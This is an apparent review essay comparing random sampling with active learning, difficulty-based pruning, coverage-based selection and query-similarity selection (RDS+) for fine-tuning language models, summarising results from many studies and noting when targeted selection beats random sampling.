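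Random sampling does worst when one category is extremely rare. In *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020) trained models to find pairs of Quora questions with the same meaning. In their test data, about one pair in 190,000 was a match. Even at one in 10,000, random sampling would need a million labels to find 100 matches, so people who build such datasets usually use rules of thumb to pick likely matches.

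The models trained on those hand-picked pairs did badly on realistic data. BERT, a language model from 2018, reached an average precision of 2.4%, where 100% means ranking every true match above every other pair. Uncertainty sampling raised this to 32.5%. On a second task, matching questions to sentences that answer them, it raised average precision from 2.4% to 20.1%. The baseline used rules of thumb to choose pairs, so these results don't show how much data uncertainty sampling saves over random sampling, but random sampling would have found almost no matches to learn from.

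Rare failures help targeting only if something can predict which prompts cause them. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested this on safety prompts given to Gemma, Google's family of open models. Only 0.63% of the responses were unsafe. Of 5,610 prompts that had produced no unsafe response in five tries, 214 (3.8%) produced at least one in 150 tries. The researchers trained a classifier to rank these prompts by risk, using only their text. The tenth it ranked riskiest contained 40 of the 214, a failure rate of 7.1%, or 1.87 times the average. A perfect ranking would have put all 214 in that tenth, for a rate ten times the average.

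*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) reports a similar improvement for AI assistants that answer questions about meetings. On four meetings, with 200 questions each, a search that adapted to earlier answers found 1.3 to 1.9 times as many failures as a fixed question bank. The study also shows that collected failures go out of date, since the strongest OpenAI model it tested failed only 17–20% of the questions that weaker OpenAI models had failed. A company that keeps upgrading its model would have to repeat much of the search each time, and people trying to fool the model would succeed less often.

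### Redundancy

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) give the most developed theory of an advantage that grows with scale. They note that reducing a model's error from 3% to 2% can take ten times as much data, which suggests that most of the added examples repeat what the model has already learned. They ask how fast error could fall if developers discarded the redundant examples.

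They analyse a perceptron, a simple neural network that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs yes or no depending on the sum's sign. A teacher perceptron with fixed weights labels a large set of random inputs. A student perceptron is then trained on the inputs and labels to recover the teacher's weights. The student's error depends on the angle between the two sets of weights. At 18 degrees, for example, student and teacher disagree on 10% of random inputs. With *n* random training examples, the error falls in proportion to 1/*n*, so halving it takes twice as much data.

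On this view, the advantage grows with scale because each random example carries less information than the one before. Sorscher and colleagues measure information by how much a label shrinks the set of weights consistent with the data seen so far. When the student is 99% accurate, it disagrees with the teacher on only about one random input in 100. The information per random example therefore falls toward zero as the dataset grows.

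Their method for discarding examples has four steps:

1. Train a rough student, the probe, briefly on all the data.
2. Compute each example's margin, which is the probe's weighted sum multiplied by the correct label (+1 or −1). A large margin means the probe gets the example right easily. A small or negative margin means the example is hard.
3. Keep only the fraction of examples with the smallest margins.
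4. Train a new student from scratch on the examples kept.

In the ideal case, the probe ranks examples exactly as the teacher would. If the fraction kept shrinks as the pool grows, the information per kept example levels off at one nat instead of falling toward zero, so each kept example shrinks the set of possible weights by a factor of about 2.7. The error then falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. As in binary search, each further tenfold reduction in error takes roughly the same number of additional examples instead of ten times as many.

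In that ideal case, the selector uses the teacher's own ranking, which nobody has in practice. A yes/no label can carry at most 0.69 nats, so some of the information must come from the selection itself. Sorscher and colleagues cite an older result that avoids this problem, in which choosing the examples that a group of student perceptrons disagree about most also gives exponential improvement.

The advantage keeps growing only if the fraction of data selected shrinks as the pool grows. If a developer always keeps the hardest 10%, the error falls exponentially at first and then returns to the 1/*n* rate of random sampling. A company that selects 5,000 questions from 50,000, and later 50,000 from 500,000, should therefore not expect the gain to keep growing. For that, the pool would have to grow much faster than the selected set.

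Which examples to keep also depends on how much data there is. When data is scarce, hard examples do worse than random ones, and keeping the easiest works best. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary is, and until the student has learned that, it can make little use of the fine detail in hard examples. When data is abundant, keeping the hard examples is better. A network trained to recognize objects in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, showed the same switch.

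Later work found similar patterns. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* used one model both to label and to select images from ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Keeping easy images worked better when that model had trained on 160,000 images, but keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* found a similar switch in language models as model size and training length increased.

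#### When the selection signal is imperfect

If the probe misplaces the boundary, the examples it ranks hardest lie near its own boundary and may be far from the teacher's. Sorscher and colleagues represent this error by an angle between the probe's weights and the teacher's. With any angle above zero, the test error falls exponentially at first and then returns to a power law. When the pool is very large, there is also a minimum fraction of it worth keeping.

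| Angle between probe and teacher | Share of inputs the probe gets wrong | Smallest fraction worth keeping | Approximate ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | None | None |
| 10° | 5.6% | 24% | 4 |
| 20° | 11% | 46% | 2 |

The last column assumes that training on the smallest useful fraction does as well as training on the whole pool, but no better. A probe that is more than 94% accurate would then cut the data needed by about a factor of four, and collecting more data would not increase that factor.

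The researchers saw the same effect with photographs of house numbers. When they selected images using a probe trained for four passes over the data, the error followed a power law. With a probe trained for 40 passes, the error fell faster. For the gain to keep growing, the selector has to become more accurate as the dataset grows. Active learning has an advantage here because it retrains the selector after every round, whereas a company that scores its data once keeps the same selection errors.

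#### The image experiments

In 2022, Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers, using CIFAR-10, Street View House Numbers and ImageNet. With random subsets, error fell with dataset size according to the usual power law. It fell faster when they selected a smaller fraction of a larger dataset.

In the experiment closest to fine-tuning a language model, a vision model pretrained on a large collection of other images was fine-tuned on the hardest part of CIFAR-10. With 10% of the images, it matched or beat the same model fine-tuned on all of them. Its fine-tuning data could also be pruned much more heavily than the data for networks trained from scratch before performance dropped.

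These experiments saved training examples but not labels, because the main difficulty scores came from networks trained on labelled images. The savings were also much smaller on ImageNet, where the best methods needed about 80% of the images to match the full dataset, a gain of about 1.25. Most scores that worked on small datasets did poorly there. Selecting images by these scores also made rare classes rarer, which hurt accuracy until the classes were partly rebalanced.

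Their most useful result for labelling budgets is probably a score that needs no labels. It uses a trained network to group similar images and treats those far from the center of their group as hard. It did as well as the best label-based scores until they had discarded 20–30% of ImageNet. A company could apply such a score before paying for labels.

### Tests on language models

*Beyond neural scaling laws* proposes pruning the huge datasets used to train large models, but few studies have measured how the advantage changes with scale in language models. *Uncovering Scaling Laws for Large Language Models via Inverse Problems* (2025) still listed as open questions how performance scales with the amount of selected data and whether the relationship differs between pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment.

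*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether a larger pool helps. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on 10,000 examples chosen from a pool of 200,000, and then on 10,000 chosen from the full pool of 5.8 million. They averaged the scores over seven tests, including school mathematics, programming and general chat.

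| How they chose the 10,000 examples | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target task, using the model's own internal representations (RDS+) | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| Similarity to the target task, using a separate model (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Similarity to the target task, using another separate model (NV-Embed) | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Random, with equal numbers from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
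| Random, without balancing | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Middling perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| Answers that the question does little to predict (IFD) | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |

The best method's lead over balanced random sampling rose from 4.2 points to 9.4 as the pool grew, as the theory predicts for a good selector. But four other selection methods got worse with the larger pool. Choosing the examples with the highest perplexity, the method closest to Sorscher's rule of keeping hard examples, came last at both sizes. A likely reason is that the perceptron theory assumes every label is right, while an unfiltered pool of millions contains many garbled or badly answered examples, which also have high perplexity.

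RDS+ selects for relevance instead of difficulty, choosing training examples similar to a few dozen or a few hundred examples of the target task. For this test it chose a separate 10,000 for each task. Its success shows that a larger pool contains more examples like the ones a developer wants, a benefit distinct from avoiding redundancy. Each selection method was run only once, so differences of a point mean little, but a 9.4-point lead is too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

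They also varied the number of examples selected, choosing a single dataset for all seven tasks from the full pool. RDS+ beat balanced random sampling at every size from 10,000 to 2.5 million. With 326,000 examples, about 6% of the pool, it nearly matched training on the full pool (50.8 against 50.9). That is up to 18 times less data, if no random sample smaller than the full pool would have done as well. Selection was worth the computing needed to score the pool only from about 326,000 examples upward. On a newer dataset and model, RDS+ beat balanced random sampling by 1.4 points when it selected 939,000 examples.

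The figures in *InstructDiff* are harder to interpret as evidence of growth. Its lead over random selection was 11.3% on a pool of 52,000 general examples and 6.7% on a pool of 100,000 mathematics examples, but the two pools differ in subject as well as size.

Some results from mathematical reasoning have no random baseline. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* collects published scores on AIME, a competition for American high-school students, for one 32-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples selected from 59,000 gave 56.7%, while using all 59,000 gave 53.3%. On the hardest AIME questions, however, scores rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million from another dataset. The larger datasets evidently contained something the hardest questions required, even if it was redundant for the average question.

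Pretraining results are stronger evidence that discarded data is not always redundant. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, models trained on unfiltered web text overtook those trained on any of the five filtered versions, once the models had at least 330 million parameters and had trained long enough. Even adding documents with their words in random order improved the larger models.

These studies vary the pool or the fraction kept. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) generate new examples throughout training, so their study comes closer to testing what happens as a company buys more of them. In each round, they find the 1,000 questions on which a small model is least certain, have a stronger model write a new question and answer based on each, and retrain the small model on everything generated so far. The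 random version bases the new questions on randomly chosen ones.

Kessler and colleagues measured the gain in data efficiency directly. On four mathematics and logic datasets, random generation needed 1.3 to 2 times as much data to match the best targeted method, which is a modest gain. They report one ratio per dataset, so their headline figures do not show whether the gain was growing. They also found that the model's uncertainty about its own answers was the best signal overall, while a separate reward model did worse than random selection on an arithmetic puzzle unlike its training data.

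In the summarization experiments of Ioannou and colleagues, the gap between active learning and random sampling narrowed as the labelling budget grew. They suggest that summarization datasets are so consistent in structure that a moderately large random sample already covers them. They conclude that active learning helps most when the budget is very small, around 150 labelled documents in their main experiments.

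## The view that random sampling is hard to beat

A random sample resembles the data it comes from in every respect, including ones that nobody thought to measure. If 2% of the support company's customer questions are about damaged deliveries, a random sample of 5,000 will contain about 100 of them, give or take 10. It will also contain roughly the right share of angry messages, two-part questions and spelling mistakes. The company doesn't need to score any questions or train an extra model to draw this sample.

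A difficulty score measures only one of the ways questions differ. If the assistant already handles damaged deliveries well, a company that keeps only its hardest questions may keep none about them, and most of its 5,000 may come from a few confusing subjects. People who favor random sampling accept that some examples teach more than others, but they doubt that selecting examples by score gains more than it loses in coverage.

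### Difficulty scores and coverage

Pandia and colleagues tested five difficulty scores, most of them borrowed from earlier work on classifiers. One is perplexity, and the other four work as follows:

- Confidence is the probability the model gives the correct answer, averaged over the passes of training. Low confidence marks a hard example.
- Variability is how much that probability changes between passes.
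- Variance of gradients is how much the answer's sensitivity to each word of the question changes during training.
- Usable information is how much the question helps the model predict the answer. Computing it takes two fine-tuned copies of the model, one trained on questions with answers and one on answers alone.

They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on three sets of multiple-choice common-sense questions: Social IQa, CommonsenseQA and CosmosQA. They picked these sets because the models had a lot to learn from them. Training on all of CosmosQA, for example, raised Llama's accuracy from 61% to 85%. For each score, they trained on the hardest questions, varying the share they kept from 1% to 75%, and compared the results with training on random samples of the same size.

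Random sampling was competitive at every size on every dataset, and it was often the best method. Among the scores, variability worked best on Social IQa and variance of gradients on the other two, so a developer could not have known which to use without trying them. Most of the curves, including random sampling's, had flattened once half of the questions were in use.

To explain this, Pandia and colleagues measured coverage in four steps:

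1. Run every training example through the model before fine-tuning, and record the model's internal representation of it, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar texts.
2. Sort the representations into *k* clusters of similar examples.
3. Work out what share of the full dataset falls in each cluster (*P*), and what share of the chosen subset does (*Q*).
4. Compare the two with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*). Here *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and KL(*P*‖*M*) is the sum over clusters of *P* × ln(*P*/*M*).

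The divergence is 0 when the subset has exactly the same mix as the full data, and 0.69 when the two share no clusters. Suppose 80% of the support company's questions are about orders and 20% are about refunds. A random sample with 78% about orders and 22% about refunds has a divergence of about 0.0003. A set of hard questions with 20% about orders and 80% about refunds has a divergence of 0.19. The result depends on *k*, so the researchers averaged over a range of values.

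Random samples had the lowest divergence of any method at every size, on every dataset and with both models. Lower divergence went with higher accuracy. The rank correlation between the two, which would be −1 if their rankings were exactly opposite, ranged from −0.71 to −0.90 across the six model-dataset pairs.

Those correlations probably overstate the effect of coverage, because they pool subsets of different sizes. A subset with 75% of the data will resemble the full dataset more closely and train a better model than one with 1%, even if coverage has no effect on accuracy. Pandia and colleagues say they have not established that coverage causes the higher accuracy.

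They also tried choosing examples for coverage directly. To select 500 examples, their method sorts the data into 500 clusters and takes one example at random from each. On the three question sets, it did about as well as random sampling and only occasionally better, though its accuracy rose more steadily as the subset grew. Random samples may already cover these datasets well, which would explain the similar results. Taking the example with the highest perplexity from each cluster, as a measure of difficulty, did not improve accuracy over taking a random one and sometimes lowered it.

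### Data that mixes many subjects

A small random sample is less likely to cover a dataset that spans many subjects. Tülu 3 is a large public collection of instruction-tuning data that includes mathematics, programming, many languages and general chat. Pandia and colleagues took 50,000 examples from it, fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on between 1% and 25% of them, and tested the resulting models on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), BBH (difficult reasoning problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

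| Share of the 50,000 kept | MMLU, random | MMLU, coverage | BBH, random | BBH, coverage | HumanEval, random | HumanEval, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.9 | 61.6 | 47.4 | 48.6 | 30.8 | 30.5 |
| 5% | 61.2 | 62.6 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 36.5 | 31.8 |
| 10% | 61.6 | 62.7 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| 15% | 61.9 | 62.1 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 36.4 | 39.6 |
| 25% | 61.7 | 62.6 | 48.2 | 48.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

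Choosing examples for coverage beat random sampling in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. A random sample of 500 examples from a mixture of subjects may include few or no examples from a small subject. Taking one example per cluster includes every cluster and stops a large group of near-identical examples from filling the sample.

The advantage is small, about 0.7 points on average, and the tests are noisy. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a gap of four points is six or seven problems, and random sampling's score fell from 36.5 to 31.1 when the sample doubled from 5% to 10%. This training barely changes the MMLU score, which was 60.9 after 500 random examples and 62.2 after all 50,000.

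The evidence against difficulty scores is much stronger at very small fractions. With 1% of the data, choosing the examples with the highest perplexity gave 11.5 on BBH and 6.5 on HumanEval, against 47.4 and 30.8 for random sampling. Results recovered with more data, and at 5%, selecting by variability gave the best BBH result of any method (49.7).

*H-MSAE* (November 2026) reports a clearer win over random sampling. Its method selects for coverage but gives more weight to high-quality examples. Models trained on the 50,000 examples it chose from Tülu 3 beat models trained on 50,000 random examples, and models trained on all 939,000, at all three scales tested. Because the method considers both quality and coverage, the result doesn't show how much coverage alone contributed.

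### Why a fixed score leaves out whole regions

*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (Ayed and Hayou, 2023) gives a mathematical reason why difficulty scores fail when developers keep only a small fraction of the data. It considers any method that scores each example separately and keeps the best-scoring fraction *r*. As the dataset grows, the cut-off score settles at a fixed value, and the training set excludes every kind of example that scores worse than the cut-off, however much data developers collect. A random sample of the same size keeps the original distribution, so a model trained on it approaches the best attainable error as the dataset grows.

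The damage is worst when labels are noisy. Suppose the support company's staff approve 95% of $10 refunds and send the other 5% to a manager for reasons that don't appear in the request. A common difficulty score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. If the model predicts a 95% chance of approval, an approved $10 refund scores 0.0025 and one sent to a manager scores 0.90. A refund near the cut-off, where both outcomes are equally likely, scores 0.25. A company that kept only the hardest requests would keep the exceptions first, and a model trained on them would learn that $10 refunds need a manager.

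Ayed and Hayou produced this effect in a simulated classification task with two labels. They calculated the scores from the true probabilities, so the scores were exact. When they kept the hardest 20% of examples, each label was concentrated in the region where the other one belonged. Even when they selected from a million examples, the model trained on the selected data was still worse than one trained on random data.

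They prove that this is a general problem for yes/no classification. If the score depends on the label and the model is flexible enough, there is always some fraction of data kept below which the method does worse than random sampling, given enough data to start with. The theorem doesn't specify that fraction. The often-quoted figure of 30% comes from experiments by Guo and colleagues (2022), in which random sampling beat most scoring methods when 30% or less of the data was kept.

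This is a serious problem for the theory that keeping hard examples gives a growing advantage, because under that theory the kept fraction must shrink as the pool grows. The two analyses reach different conclusions partly because their assumptions about labels differ. In the perceptron model of Sorscher and colleagues, the teacher always gives the same input the same label, so there are no exceptions to select. Selecting examples with scores that don't use labels keeps the model from learning the exceptions, but the model still gets no information about the discarded regions.

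Ayed and Hayou's remedy is to spend part of the budget on random examples. In their simulation, they chose 90% of the training set by score and drew the other 10% at random from the rejected examples. They gave each random example more weight in training to restore the data's original balance. If 20% of the data were kept this way, each random example would count 41 times as much as one chosen by score. With this correction, the model's disadvantage disappeared at every fraction of data kept, once there was enough data. But they say the method doesn't reliably beat plain random sampling, so it is better seen as protection against a bad score than as a way to get a gain that grows with scale.

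### Budgets of a few hundred examples

Ioannou and colleagues found that active learning helped summarization most at around 150 labelled documents. Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*, found almost no benefit in translation with a similar number of examples. They fine-tuned three models to translate English into Afrikaans, German and Filipino. They used six active-learning strategies, each to select 100 sentences from a pool of 10,000. Four strategies favoured sentences the model was uncertain about, and two favoured variety.

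That gave 54 comparisons with random sampling. The active strategy did significantly better in seven of them, by less than two points on a 100-point scale. These significance tests are weak because each result comes from only three runs, but the active strategy also had a higher average score in only 27 of the 54 comparisons. The results with 500 sentences were similar.

Flores and colleagues then tested the assumption behind these strategies, that uncertain or varied training data makes a better model. They drew 100 random sets of 100 sentences, fine-tuned a model on each, and checked whether 11 measures of uncertainty and variety predicted which sets would work best. Together, the measures explained 5% to 15% of the variation in scores. Eleven columns of random numbers would explain about 11% of the variation among 100 results on average, so the measures did about as well as chance.

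The order of the training sentences mattered much more. The researchers took ten sets of 100 sentences and trained on each set in ten different orders. Order accounted for 53% to 90% of the variation in scores, and for 65% to 94% with 500 sentences. In one ordering of the Filipino data, the model saw the word *panalangin* ("prayer") late in the first pass and went on to insert it wrongly in 253 of 1,012 test sentences. In another ordering, it saw the word earlier and did not make this mistake. Differences between selection strategies are hard to detect with so little data, and a company that compared two strategies with one run each would mostly be measuring the effect of training order.

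They also sorted candidate sentences by how well the model already translated them, and trained on 500 from each tenth of the range. Models generally improved most from sentences they could already translate fairly well, while the active strategies tended to avoid the easiest sentences. This fits Sorscher and colleagues' finding that easy examples are better to train on when data is scarce. Some hard sentences may also have had bad reference translations, though they found no sign of this in the Filipino data, the only set they checked by hand.

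These experiments stop at 500 examples, so they are evidence about how a project should begin, but not about whether targeting starts to help at 50,000.

### Changing the model later

Another practical advantage of a random sample is that it doesn't depend on any particular model. An actively chosen dataset reflects the weaknesses of the model used to choose it. If the support company spends a year labelling questions that confused its old assistant and then switches to a new one, those questions may no longer be the useful ones.

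Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested this with three classifiers: a support vector machine, a convolutional network and a recurrent network. They used one model to choose examples from a labelled pool, then trained either the same model or a different one on them. The four text datasets covered tasks such as telling positive reviews from negative ones.

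Active learning beat random sampling in 60.9% of cases when the same model chose the data and trained on it, but in 37.5% when a different model trained on the data. On customer reviews, for example, a convolutional network reached 74.8% accuracy with examples it had chosen, 74.1% with random examples, and 71.5% with examples chosen by a recurrent network.

They also found that a company would have trouble picking the right strategy. In 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and training-set size, at least one active strategy beat random sampling, but the winning strategy varied. An early lead did not reliably last, and even changing the networks' initial word representations noticeably affected the results.

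Active learning helped consistently on a different task, finding the names of people, places and organizations in text, even when the data was used to train a model other than the one that selected it. The models in this study were far smaller than today's language models, and most of them learned the task nearly from scratch. The 37.5% figure is therefore a reason to test for this problem, but not an estimate of how often it would occur now.

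### Selecting from millions of examples

Work on language models has also found that the best method changes with the setting. Diddee and Ippolito compared published methods for selecting instruction data with random sampling in more than 60 configurations. They chose up to 10,000 examples from datasets of 15,000 to 196,000 and fine-tuned an early 7-billion-parameter Llama model on them. In a head-to-head test of answer quality, only one strategy beat random sampling throughout, and it lost nearly 15% of its lead when the budget rose from 5,000 to 10,000 examples. On one dataset, another strategy was the best with a budget of 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000.

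The strategies also cost money to run. Scoring a dataset of 52,000 examples with one of them cost about $111, while fine-tuning on the whole dataset cost about $16. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) gave selection and training a single computing budget and found that many powerful selection methods were almost never the best way to use it. Methods based on perplexity or gradients made sense only if the selecting model was five or ten times smaller than the one being trained.

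The most important evidence against the view that random sampling is hard to beat comes from Ivison and colleagues, who enlarged the pool from 200,000 to 5.8 million examples. Most selection methods got worse as the pool grew, but RDS+ rose from 46.4 to 50.5, while balanced random sampling (equal numbers from each source) stayed at 41 to 42.

RDS stands for "representation-based data similarity". The method works as follows:

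1. Collect a small set of queries, which are sample questions from the target task with their answers.
2. Run a pretrained language model over every query and every example in the pool. For each token (a word or piece of a word), record the numbers in the model's last layer.
3. Average these numbers over the text to get one representation per example, giving later tokens more weight. In a text of three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The model reads from left to right, so the later tokens carry information about more of the text.
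4. Measure how similar each pool example's representation is to each query's, using the cosine of the angle between them.
5. Let the queries take turns. Each one picks the most similar example that is still available, until the dataset is full.

Selecting examples for each query in turn stops any one query from filling the dataset with examples like itself. To build a single dataset for several tasks, the method scores each pool example by its closest match among a task's queries, then selects examples for each task in turn. Averaging the scores across tasks worked worse (47.9 against 50.9). Mathematics examples tend to have higher similarity scores than general chat, so averaging would let them dominate.

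The queries give RDS+ information that random sampling doesn't have. When RDS+ chose 10,000 examples from the full pool separately for each task, the scores were as follows.

| Test | Queries given to RDS+ | Balanced random | RDS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 285 | 45.3 | 47.5 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 8 | 16.5 | 33.9 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 81 | 40.2 | 42.9 |
| TyDiQA (questions in many languages) | 9 | 50.9 | 54.9 |
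| HumanEval (programming) | 16 | 28.2 | 32.4 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 500 | 78.0 | 88.5 |
| AlpacaEval (general chat) | 50 | 29.0 | 53.5 |

GSM8k and AlpacaEval account for nearly two-thirds of the total lead. Eight worked mathematics problems were enough to double the GSM8k score, because the method used them to find the step-by-step reasoning examples in the pool.

This result mainly shows what the argument for random sampling depends on. A random sample covers the inputs a model will face only if the pool it comes from does. Ivison and colleagues' pool was a collection of public datasets, one of which supplied 4.1 million of the 5.8 million examples. A random sample of that collection is very different from a test of school mathematics. Random sampling suits the support company much better, because its pool is last year's real customer questions.

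### How the advantage changes with size

Developers usually want one dataset for many purposes, so Ivison and colleagues also chose 326,000 examples for all seven tasks together, matching the size of the Tülu 2 training set, which people had assembled by hand from the same sources. RDS+ averaged 50.9, compared with 49.5 for the hand-made set and 47.5 for balanced random sampling. Only one other method, which used a separate model to measure similarity to the queries, beat balanced random sampling, by half a point.

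Training on 326,000 examples chosen by RDS+ worked about as well as training on all 5.8 million, and training on more than a million worked better. Some of the pool was therefore harmful, or at least displaced training on more useful examples. If the two strategies had been converging only because there were fewer different examples left to choose, RDS+ would have approached the full-pool score without passing it.

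Given the same total compute, RDS+ beats random sampling only when selecting about 326,000 examples or more, because it has to score the whole pool. Ivison and colleagues estimate that scoring an example takes a third as much compute as training on it, so scoring the pool of 5.8 million takes as much as training on about 1.9 million. That is nearly 200 times the compute needed to train on 10,000 examples, and about six times the compute needed to train on 326,000. A developer can reduce the scoring compute by storing the representations and reusing them, or by scoring with a smaller model.

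The choice of scoring model mattered little, which is encouraging after Lowell and colleagues' results. Ivison and colleagues used eight different models to select data and trained eight models on each selection. The average score ranged only from 60.5 to 63.0 across the selectors, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters selected nearly as well as ones with 70 billion. Selecting by similarity to a query appears to transfer between models better than selecting by uncertainty, probably because similarity depends mostly on the text and much less on one model's weaknesses.

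But RDS+ saves less labeling than these results might suggest. The method compares queries with complete examples, including their answers, so the answers must already exist. When the researchers used only the questions, the average score on the smaller pool fell from 46.4 to 43.2, only 1 point above the 42.2 for balanced random sampling. The support company could use RDS+ to pick the best 5,000 of its 50,000 existing answers, but it would gain much less from using it to decide which new questions to answer.

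### How much depends on the queries

Ivison and colleagues took their queries from the same tests they used for evaluation, though not the same questions. They then repeated the 326,000-example experiment with queries from other sources. Queries from Arena Hard, a benchmark built from difficult user questions, gave an average of 50.4, almost as good as queries from the tests themselves. Queries from WildChat, a set of ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, gave 47.8, barely above balanced random sampling.

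With a newer model and pool, RDS+ did much worse than random sampling when its queries were poorly chosen. Ivison and colleagues selected 939,000 examples from an unfiltered version of Tülu 3 and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them. RDS+ scored 76.1 with samples from the target tests as queries, and balanced random sampling scored 74.7. With queries from Arena Hard, RDS+ scored 67.3, more than seven points below random sampling. It did well on general chat but lost about 19 points on multilingual questions and 21 on questions about a passage. In the same experiment, random sampling also beat the official, hand-assembled Tülu 3 training set, which scored 73.3.

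Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) independently retested RDS+ and similar methods in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. They selected between 500 and 10,000 examples from a smaller version of the Tülu 2 pool, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them, and averaged each result over three runs. Targeted methods usually beat random sampling at the small sizes, but as the number of examples grew, random sampling often matched or beat many of them. RDS+ kept its lead on school mathematics at every size, while random sampling was competitive on programming at the larger sizes.

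They also tested whether examples more similar to the queries are more useful for training. They ranked the pool by similarity, divided it into tenths, and trained a model on 500 examples from each. If similarity measures usefulness, the model trained on the closest tenth should do best and the one trained on the farthest tenth worst. This held fairly well for LESS, which needs more compute because it compares how training on each example would change the model's weights. For RDS+ the pattern was weak, and on BBH the farthest tenth gave the lowest error on the queries. With a different pool, however, RDS+ did as well as LESS or better on the final tests, and no method was best in every setting.

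Nayak and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the advantage shrinks. For a simplified kind of model, it puts an upper limit on how much better the ideal targeted set of *B* examples can be than a random one. The limit is proportional to the sum of four terms:

- one that falls as *B*^(−1/*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions in the representation
- one that falls as 1/√*B*
- the distance between the pool as a whole and the queries
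- the distance between the queries and the best set that the pool can supply.

The last two terms help interpret Ivison and colleagues' results. The distance between the pool and the queries doesn't shrink as the budget grows, so if the pool is unlike the target task, random sampling may never catch up. If the pool closely matches the task, as it would for the support company, that term is small and the limit falls toward zero as *B* increases.

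However, the theorem is a poor guide to how fast this happens. In the experiment that Nayak and colleagues use to illustrate it, *d* is 8,192, so the first term falls by less than 0.1% between 500 and 10,000 examples, while the measured advantage over random sampling shrank much faster. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the advantage, and a fall in that limit doesn't prove that the advantage itself falls.

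Nayak and colleagues measure a shrinking accuracy gap at equal dataset sizes, but that gap can shrink even if the data-efficiency gain does not. In Ivison and colleagues' experiment, balanced random sampling was 3.4 points behind RDS+ at 326,000 examples and was still behind when both had 2.5 million. Balanced random sampling therefore needed at least 7 times as many examples to match the accuracy that RDS+ reached with 326,000.

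## The view that the answer depends on noise, budget and the selection signal

Researchers who hold the third view accept both that binary search gives a gain that grows without limit and that the active strategies Flores and colleagues tried on translation did no better than random selection. They look for the conditions that produce each result, and have studied how noisy the labels are, how many labels a developer can afford, and how reliable the selector is.

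### Label noise

In learning theory, noise is the error rate of the best rule available to the learner. The symbol ν (nu) denotes this rate, and ε denotes the learner's additional error. If the best rule the assistant could learn agrees with staff on 90% of refund requests, ν is 0.1, and an assistant that disagrees with staff on 11% has an ε of 0.01.

*Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case* (Kääriäinen, 2006) shows that active-learning algorithms can be adapted to labels that are wrong at random, up to some fixed rate, without losing their exponential saving, by asking for the same label several times. If each staff member independently misjudges 10% of refunds, a majority vote of nine is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Twenty steps of binary search then take 180 labels instead of 20, while random sampling needs at least a million for the same precision.

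Kääriäinen doubted that such noise is more realistic than no noise. Staff often disagree about a refund because the request is ambiguous, and asking more people doesn't resolve the ambiguity. For this harder case, Kääriäinen proved that there is always some data on which every active learner needs at least about ν²/ε² labels.

*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) raised this minimum to about dν²/ε², where *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible combination. For a single refund cut-off, *d* is 1, because no cut-off sends a $10 refund to a manager while approving a $500 one.

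An example from their proof translates easily to refunds. Suppose staff approve 80% of requests unanimously. The other 20% fall into ten unrelated types, and staff approve each type either 51% or 49% of the time. The best rule follows the slight majority for each type and still disagrees with staff on about 10% of all requests. Telling a 51% approval rate from a 49% one takes about 10,000 labels, so targeting the ten types takes about 100,000. Random sampling needs about 500,000, because four in five of its labels go to the unanimous requests, and those are the only labels that targeting saves. If the split were 50.1 to 49.9, both strategies would need 100 times as many labels and the gain would still be fivefold.

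Leaving out constants and *d*, and assuming a rule as simple as a single cut-off, the numbers of labels needed are roughly

random ≈ (ν + ε) / ε²

targeted ≈ ν² / ε² + log₂(1/ε).

| Excess error ε | Random, ν = 0.1 | Targeted, ν = 0.1 | Gain, ν = 0.1 | Random, ν = 0 | Targeted, ν = 0 | Gain, ν = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 10 | 3.3 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 1,100 | 107 | 10.3 | 100 | 6.6 | 15 |
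| 0.001 | 101,000 | 10,010 | 10.1 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 10,010,000 | 1,000,013 | 10.0 | 10,000 | 13.3 | 750 |

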